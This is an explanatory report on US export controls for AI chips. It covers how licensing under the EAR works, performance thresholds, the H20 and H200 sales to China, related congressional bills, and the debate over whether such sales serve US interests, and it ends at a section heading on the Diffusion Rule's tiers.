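# US proposals to tighten AI chip export rules and to require investment in return for access

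## How US controls on AI chips work

The United States has restricted exports of the chips that train and run advanced AI since October 2022. The controls first covered sales to China and now also cover countries and companies through which Chinese buyers might get the same chips. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a much wider rule that would have required licenses for AI chip exports worldwide and made the largest purchases conditional on investment in US data centers or on security guarantees. The department withdrew that draft on March 13, and in November it issued a narrower rule on diversion (the movement of lawfully exported chips to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid) and on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

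US controls on AI chips all fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### The chips and the few firms that make them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. That arithmetic mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations done at the same time. An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 therefore has thousands of simple arithmetic units, while an ordinary server processor has dozens of more versatile ones. The accelerator's units sit idle if numbers arrive too slowly, so manufacturers mount stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, right beside the processor.

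The EAR rank these chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. If it does 2,000 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, it still scores 16,000, so lower precision does not by itself raise the score. The H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory, both score slightly below 16,000.

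No single chip can train a leading model. The model is too big for one chip's memory, and the arithmetic would take one chip centuries. Developers split the work among thousands of chips or more, each of which handles part of the model or part of the data and passes its results to the others at every step. Fast links let these chips work together as one machine, called a cluster. Training therefore depends on how much compute (computing power) someone can bring together. A few dozen chips matter little, but an export rule that allows many small orders can let through enough chips to build a cluster.

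The supply of these chips is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, and AMD is its main American rival. Both rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for their most advanced processors. Three companies (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. The factories depend on American design software and production equipment. A government with legal power over these few firms can decide who gets new chips, which it could not do for most goods. It has less control after the first sale, when the chips pass to server makers, distributors and data centers in dozens of countries.

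### One sale, step by step

An American company that wants to sell servers containing several thousand Nvidia chips to a data center operator in Malaysia has to establish five facts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists in *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. These facts determine the seller's obligations, and a mistake about them does not excuse it from needing a license.

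An exporter first has to classify its product. The Commerce Control List puts AI chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The exporter can classify the product itself or ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer.

For most goods, the exporter next looks up the destination country on a chart. AI chips have their own list of destinations, in the part of the EAR on regional stability. The Bureau of Industry and Security added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that list in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), because it considered the risk of diversion there unacceptable. If the Malaysian operator belonged to an American parent company, the seller could ship without a license and file reports instead.

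The buyer and the use can each trigger a license requirement even when the destination country does not. A headquarters test applies to any company that is based in, or whose ultimate parent is based in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR), which includes China. Since November 2026, the seller has also needed a license if it knows that the data center will rent out large amounts of compute to such companies. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS publishes lists of warning signs ("red flags") and expects exporters to follow them up.

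The EAR contain exceptions that let some controlled goods be shipped without a license, but these generally do not override the prohibitions on particular users and uses. Our seller does not qualify for an exception, so it applies for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* describes the review process. BIS has nine days to approve the application, return it, give notice that it intends to refuse, or refer it to other agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS assumes that an agency that does not respond has no objection. If the agencies disagree, the chair of an interagency operating committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting agency can appeal to an advisory committee, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the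 President. The time limits add up to 90 days, the maximum the EAR allow before an application must be resolved or referred to the President.

Applications can take much longer in practice, because several steps that matter in chip sales don't count toward the time limit. One is a pre-license check, in which US officials establish whether the buyer is who it claims to be. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account. Another is a request for a government-to-government assurance, a written promise by the buyer's government about how the goods will be used. BIS can seek one where it would otherwise refuse the license, so the security guarantees in the March 2026 draft had a precedent in ordinary licensing. A third is negotiation with the applicant over conditions.

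If BIS intends to deny a license, it must give the legal basis and describe any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial. An approved license covers only the items, parties and use in the application. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue. BIS can also revoke any license without notice.

License conditions still apply after the goods are exported, and the exporter must inform the other parties of them. For sales of H200-class chips to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires, among other things, that an independent laboratory in the United States test samples from each shipment and that the buyer screen its own remote customers. The bureau's *Period of retention* requires the exporter to keep its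 records for five years from the export or from any later resale or diversion that it knows of, whichever comes last.

### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

The outcome of an application depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse by default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, the use and the safeguards without presuming either outcome. In October 2023, BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most AI chip exports outside the embargoed countries.

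Companies tend to treat a presumption of denial as a ban, although it is not formally one. In January 2026, BIS moved exports of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

The January change covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips shipped there from a third country stayed under the presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China to get the easier review. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia also still faced the presumption of denial, so on paper it had a better chance of getting them for a data center in China.

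### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

US export law covers many Nvidia chips that never enter the United States, but go from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler elsewhere in Asia and then to the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists several ways an item can be "subject to the EAR". Anything inside the United States qualifies, and so does anything of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made goods qualify if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for destinations such as Iran and Cuba.

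The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it turns on how a factory makes the item and not on what is inside. For AI chips it has two parts:

- The chip (or the computer containing it) must be on the control list, and it must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant where such technology or software produced the plant itself or a major piece of its equipment.
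- The exporter must know that it is going to any location worldwide, which excludes nothing.

TSMC's advanced factories contain a lot of American equipment, so the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip made there. Anyone selling those chips from Taiwan has to check the destination, buyer and use, just as an exporter in California does, but not every sale needs a US license. A shipment to Malaysia now needs a license or an exclusion, while one to Japan may need neither.

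The worldwide reach of the direct product rule is fairly new. In 2023 BIS extended the rule from China to further countries of concern, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made it global. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers for chip exports, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but kept the direct product rule's global scope. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), considers the rescission with that scope left in place a major development. Because US jurisdiction is already worldwide, a future worldwide licensing rule would not have to extend it first.

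A contract manufacturer makes chips to other companies' designs and, unlike a seller of finished servers, may not be able to tell whether a given design will end up in a data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). When a factory or a chip packager exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centers until somebody shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license.

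### What an Entity List listing does

The Entity List is a register of named companies, institutions and people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and its partner agencies add those they reasonably believe to be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved. According to BIS, exporters then need a license for the items specified in the entry, in addition to meeting the control list's ordinary requirements. These items can include goods that would otherwise need no license. Each entry also has its own license review policy, such as a presumption of denial or case-by-case review.

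Some Entity List entries carry a footnote that widens the foreign direct product rule. Under footnote 4, a product made abroad with specified US technology needs a license whenever the listed company is the buyer, middleman or end user, even if the product is far less advanced than an AI chip. In October 2023 BIS applied this footnote to two Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries then needed a BIS license to send the finished chips to these companies, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. The listing cut the designers off from foreign factories as well as from American goods.

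A listed company can get around a list of names by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. It then suspended the extension for a year, until November 9, 2026, though it may prolong the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). For AI chips, the headquarters test restricts many of the same subsidiaries, because a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needs a license whether or not its parent is listed.

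### The first rules and the aims behind them

The October 2022 rule created the control list entries for AI chips and for computers containing them. It also restricted sales for supercomputers in China and sales of equipment for making advanced chips. A year later BIS rewrote the performance thresholds, extended the chip controls to more countries of concern and tightened the rules for Chinese-owned companies outside China.

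Both came out as interim final rules, which take effect before or while the public comments. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish a proposal first. Some companies complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule and that others would give up lawful trade to be safe. BIS (2023) rejected the complaint about complexity, though it simplified the text. It defended its speed by arguing that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

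The official purpose of the controls has been military from the beginning. BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance, and that AI models trained on these chips could improve the design and use of weapons. In November 2026 it listed similar dangers, including cyber-espionage and disinformation. The license requirement applies to every company based in China, not just military buyers, because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system and an exporter has little way to tell which.

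That breadth is the main reason to think the controls have a wider aim of keeping the US ahead in AI generally. Morrison Foerster describes them as part of an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, both military and civilian. BIS's own language supports this reading, but the goal of "leadership" can also be used to justify sales. In January 2026, BIS cited the benefits of US leadership in AI to justify considering sales of H200s to China. It capped those sales at half the volume shipped to American customers and required that they not delay American orders. People who think the US lead depends on China's shortage of chips will want to refuse such sales, but some sales look sensible if the lead depends on the revenue and reach of American chipmakers.

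The November 2026 license requirement for data centers exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems are a large and profitable use of AI chips in China, so the exemption fits less well with a still harsher reading, that the United States wants to hold back the Chinese economy as a whole.

The US government also uses the controls to bargain. It suspended the ownership rule in November 2025 after a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earth exports. The March 2026 draft would have attached an investment condition to the largest chip purchases. In the November 2026 rule, the government threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a trade policy tool. Bargaining is in tension with the security case for the controls, because a control is useful in a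 negotiation only if the government is willing to relax it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has to process the licenses, but the origin of the November rule suggests that BIS no longer makes the policy alone. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury Department directed the work and wrote the text. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

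The November text also uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules use "artificial intelligence" or "AI", following Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, and the phrase does not imply a more capable kind of system.

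### Timeline

- October 2022: BIS requires licenses for exports of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS revises the chip thresholds and extends the controls to more countries.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and, separately, the due diligence rule for chip factories and packagers.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
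- November 2025: BIS suspends for a year the extension of Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries.
- January 2026: BIS opens sales of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review.
- March 2026: The Commerce Department withdraws its draft rule on worldwide licensing and investment.
- September 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14434 on the term "super intelligence".
- November 2026: BIS issues the rule on remote access and diversion and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

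## Choosing which chips to restrict and which to sell to China

A rule that restricts only advanced chips needs a definition of "advanced" that an exporter can check against a data sheet. The EAR use two numbers, total processing performance and performance density. Neither accounts for a chip's memory, which largely determines how fast the chip can run a trained model. The US government can still license some restricted chips for sale to China, which is a political choice. It has changed its policy on these licenses several times since April 2025, and the Chinese government has also changed its policy on buying the chips.

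### The two scores and their thresholds

The formula for the first score is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these operations the chip can theoretically perform each second at its peak. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia often advertises a speed that assumes half of the numbers are zeros and can be skipped. The EAR exclude this speedup, so an exporter may have to halve the advertised figure.

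Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's dies (the pieces of silicon inside the package). Dies with older, flat transistors don't count toward the area, but current AI processors don't use such dies for arithmetic.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its original thresholds with two simpler paragraphs of the control list:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
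- 3A090.b covers a weaker band of data center chips. They have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS was more lenient with the weaker band. It created a license exception that let exporters ship some of these chips after notifying it.

The density test covers smaller chips that a customer could combine. Suppose Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal pieces and sold them separately. A buyer could wire them back together, and each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold. But each piece would also have a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would still be about 19 and it would fall under 3A090.a.

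Nvidia rates the H100 at 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second without the shortcut for zeros, which gives a TPP of about 15,830. Its die measures 814 square millimeters. The H200 has the same processor, so both of its scores match the H100's. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a die of the same size. The B200 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation and joins two dies of around 800 square millimeters each.

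| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Over the 3A090 thresholds? | Within the January 2026 ceiling for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | Yes | No |

The H20 misses the first test in 3A090.b by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 points of density.

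### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 GB. An H100 reads 3,350 GB a second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens a second. The limit is about 57 for the H20 and 69 for the H200. By this measure the H20 is faster than the H100, although it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

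Operators usually group requests, though, so that each pass through the memory serves dozens of users. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, and the H100 is faster. Arithmetic also limits most of training and how fast a chip can process a long prompt. TPP is therefore a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training but a poor one to its value for answering users. That weakness matters more now that models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. It also affects training, because in reinforcement learning a model generates huge numbers of attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

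### Designing chips to fit under a threshold

The first thresholds, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it combined high arithmetic performance with links to other chips of 600 GB a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, Chinese versions of the A100 and H100 that had the same arithmetic performance but links of 400 GB a second. In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the test, which brought both chips under the export controls.

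Nvidia then designed the H20 around the new thresholds. It switched off many of the arithmetic circuits on a full-size die and kept the fast memory. The unused silicon still counts as area, so switching off circuits lowers both TPP and the density score. Nvidia also modified a gaming card, the RTX 4090, whose TPP of about 5,300 was over the limit. The Chinese version, the 4090D, has about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

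None of this was illegal, and publishing a threshold tends to encourage it. Exporters need a fixed number to know what they may sell, but chip designers can use the same number to stay under the limit. BIS can respond by measuring more features of a chip, by setting the threshold somewhat below the level that worries it, or by writing to a company about a particular chip, as it did with the H20.

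### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that exports of the H20 to China would need a license. The EAR let BIS do this without publishing a rule. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The letter thus restricted chips by bandwidth, which TPP leaves out, but it applied only to Nvidia. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

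The government reversed course in July. Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licenses, and it applied to resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role in the rise of PRC AI companies like DeepSeek", according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair NVIDIA's H20 Is a Powerful Chip*.

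In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

The payment was never worth much, because the Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials pressed companies to avoid it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 percent payment would be about $7.5 million.

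### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 percent. He excluded the Blackwell chips and the generation after them. The H200 was still a large step up from the H20, with 6.7 times its total processing performance (TPP).

BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, by moving to case-by-case review. The applicant must document that the sale meets a list of conditions, but the agencies can still refuse an application that meets all of them.

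The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an eligible chip to have both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The bandwidth limit stops designers from pairing modest processing power with the fastest memory, as Nvidia did with the H20. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. By AMD's published speeds, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau appears to have set the TPP limit to fit that chip. The H200 is well within the limits.

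The rule's introduction caps shipments to China and Macau at half of the product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The binding text instead applies the 50 percent to aggregate total processing performance (TPP), counted from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. The two versions give the same result for identical chips. If American customers had bought a million H200s, the cap would allow 500,000 for China. Because the count is cumulative, an older chip with a long sales history keeps a large allowance even after Americans stop buying it. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would have an allowance of zero, so the cap discourages companies from designing another. BIS also says in its summary that eligible chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

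To protect American supply, the applicant must certify that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the sale will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. BIS would struggle to check the second promise, because it depends on what TSMC would have made instead. That promise also doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory, which comes from other factories and can be just as scarce. The rule protects memory supply only indirectly, through the promise about delays.

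An independent laboratory samples each shipment and checks the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed against the application. These tests can establish that the chips are the ones on the license, but they can't show what happens to them in China. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no Chinese parent and no financial interest in the sale. BIS can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason.

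Customer screening handles that task. The applicant confirms that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or for a company on the Entity List. It also describes the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers, and lists any remote users based in or owned from China or seven other countries.

A buyer that rents out the chips must accept two further limits. It may not transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named on the license, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the limit on weights would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on licensed H200s, though several of the likely buyers routinely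 publish such models. BIS says it will routinely check that the certifications are accurate, by any method it considers appropriate, but doesn't describe how it would do so inside a Chinese data center.

### How the government collects the 25 percent

The January rule does not mention the payment, which the government collects as a tariff when the chips enter the United States, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on January 14, 2026, under a law that allows import duties on national security grounds, and exempted chips for American data centers and some other domestic uses.

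The tariff applies to H200s bound for China because they must pass through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review. The importer pays customs 25 percent of the chips' declared value, the laboratory tests a sample, and the exporter sends the shipment on to China.

The 25 percent payment is a tariff, so it depends on the value declared at the border and is due whether or not the Chinese buyer ever takes delivery. Reports often describe it as a share of each sale, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* does. The tariff also differs in legal form from the 15 percent share of H20 revenue, which was based on an agreement with the companies. This difference matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

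### What has reached China

BIS approved far more chips than China accepted, and Nvidia has now stopped shipping them. The best evidence on approvals is the license records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China and more than 879,000 approved. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

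The committee objected that the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. That list is separate from the EAR's definition of a military end user, so a company can be on it and still qualify for a license. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the export approvals.

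Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The obstacle was China's requirement that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, approve every purchase.

The Chinese government loosened its policy that month, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

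In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000, which is lower than the committee's later figure for Tencent. The license records are the better source for the size of the allowance, though they also include AMD chips. Chinese regulators wanted most of the allowance kept off the mainland and directed buyers toward Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

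By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by then, which suggests that tens of thousands had reached the mainland.

Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and systems of the H200's generation, called Hopper, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, so most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong were probably still unsold.

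On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included none. AsiaOne reported that she did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. The licenses and the January rule remain in place, so sales could resume.

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later, and they announced no change on chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described export controls as one of the large disputes that remained. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him on "a paucity of orders from the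 Chinese". But applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies wanted to buy and that their own government was holding them back. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, a few weeks before the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

### Bills to restrict the sales or put American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, one of two approaches Congress has tried, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. The January rule contains a weaker version of the requirement, under which the seller certifies that nobody in the United States will have to wait.

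The AI OVERWATCH Act would instead treat chip exports somewhat like arms sales. Mast introduced it in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's H200 announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the administration would have to notify Congress of any sale to adversaries involving a chip at least as capable as the H20. Lawmakers would then have 30 days to review the sale. The H20 falls below the 3A090 thresholds, so the bill would put into law a broader definition than the one BIS uses.

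Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) noted that it had a prominent opponent in the White House. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the version that passed would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years, and that some of Trump's supporters saw the bill as an attack on his authority. Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act* adds that the bill, H.R. 6875, would require by statute a license from the head of BIS. BIS could no longer drop the requirement by changing its own regulations.

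Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act a few days before the H200 announcement. The bill would have required the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse licenses for chips better than those China could already buy.

The committee vote is the last known step for the AI OVERWATCH Act. If Congress has not passed the bill by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

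### Whether to sell

The commercial argument for the sales is that they earn American companies money to develop the next generation of chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling surrender of that market "a disservice to our country". The usual reply is that chipmakers can sell all their chips to buyers outside China. In MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan*, Mast says he wants American and allied companies to get the best chips without competing with Chinese buyers. This reply is persuasive for chips that TSMC has yet to make, because Chinese and American orders may need the same factory time. It is less persuasive for the H200s already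 in Hong Kong, which Nvidia might have to sell at a discount to customers who would prefer newer chips.

Supporters also argue that the sales keep China dependent on US chips. They say that engineers who wrote and tuned their code for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch to Huawei's, but will switch anyway if they can't buy Nvidia's. Huawei would then gain the customers and experience it needs to compete abroad. Companies made a similar argument in their comments on the first controls. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a warning from those comments that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap, and replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls.

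But the Chinese government understands the argument too and rations its imports accordingly. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported analysts' view that the government allowed some H200s in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it stayed focused on self-sufficiency. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) judged that the chips had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese ones were already taking over the market. If China buys foreign chips only to cover a shortage until its own factories catch up, it will not become dependent on them in the way Lutnick had in mind.

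The rationing is also some evidence for the supporters' view. Chinese officials would have little reason to leave 600,000 chips in a warehouse unless they believed that imports would hurt domestic chipmakers. Whether they are right depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei lacks customers, each H200 sold in China takes an order away from it. If it lacks manufacturing capacity, it will sell every chip it can make, and an imported H200 adds to the compute that Chinese companies have. Reports of strong unmet demand in China suggest that manufacturing capacity is the more likely limit for now, which weakens the case for selling. That could change within a few years as Chinese factories expand.

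Opponents of the sales care most about that added compute. At a hearing on January 14, Mast said that if Nvidia sold freely to China, "the CCP would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but they warned that more American chips could speed up its military and AI programs. In his opening statement, published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), Mast argued that AI helps to improve AI, so in this race "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead", which is a reason to act early.

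Defenders of the policy reply that the H200 is a generation old and that the cap keeps China's supply below America's. Bessent added that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". But the H200's age is less of a safeguard than defenders suggest, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips with more of them. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 387,000 B200s. The buyer would pay more for electricity and have a harder time linking the chips together, but large Chinese companies can manage both. Bessent's remark may even support the case against the sales, since a country with poor chips of its own has more to gain from imported ones.

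A more modest defense of the January rule is that it has done little harm, because few H200s have reached the mainland. That is due more to Chinese import policy than to the American conditions, under which BIS had approved 879,000 chips by the end of May. BIS can revoke the licenses, but the chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States, and the Chinese government could let them in at short notice.

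## Choosing which countries and buyers need a license

BIS can block the sale of a chip to a company in Shanghai and let the same chip go to one in Tokyo without a license. Most countries fall between these two cases. Nearly all their demand for chips is legitimate, but some of the chips end up with Chinese companies. Exporters can't know what every buyer intends, so the rules rely on facts exporters can check, such as the destination, the home country of the buyer's parent company, or whether the buyer's name is on a list.

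### Five ways to draw the line

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country tiers with caps | Large purchases outside a trusted group of countries | Diversion through trusted countries, and small orders if they are exempt | Resentment in the lower tiers, and a running count for each country |
| Worldwide license | Every sale, wherever the chips go | Buyers who deceive the reviewers | Review of thousands of harmless orders |
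| List of risky transit countries | Sales into known hubs, whoever the buyer is | Smugglers who move to an unlisted country | Delay for honest buyers in the listed countries |
| Headquarters test | Subsidiaries that Chinese companies own openly, in any country | Front companies with no Chinese parent on paper | Research into each buyer's ownership |
| Approved buyers | Large buyers that have not passed a vetting | Buyers whose conduct changes after approval | Inspections, and an advantage for big companies that can afford the process |

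Governments usually combine these methods. An approved-buyer list, for example, only works alongside a license requirement, because the benefit of passing the vetting is not having to apply for a license for each shipment. BIS opened its approved-buyer program to foreign data centers in 2024, and the United Arab Emirates now has an approved-buyer list too.

The best method depends on how Chinese companies get the chips. A headquarters test is precise and takes little work if they buy through subsidiaries they own openly, but it fails to identify them if they use a front company with a Malaysian director and a Singaporean bank account. A license requirement lets officials compare the order with intelligence reports or visit the site, but they start from the same paperwork as the exporter and can be fooled too. A worldwide requirement leaves smugglers no unlicensed country to route chips through,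 but it also makes BIS spend much of its time on buyers it has no reason to suspect.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

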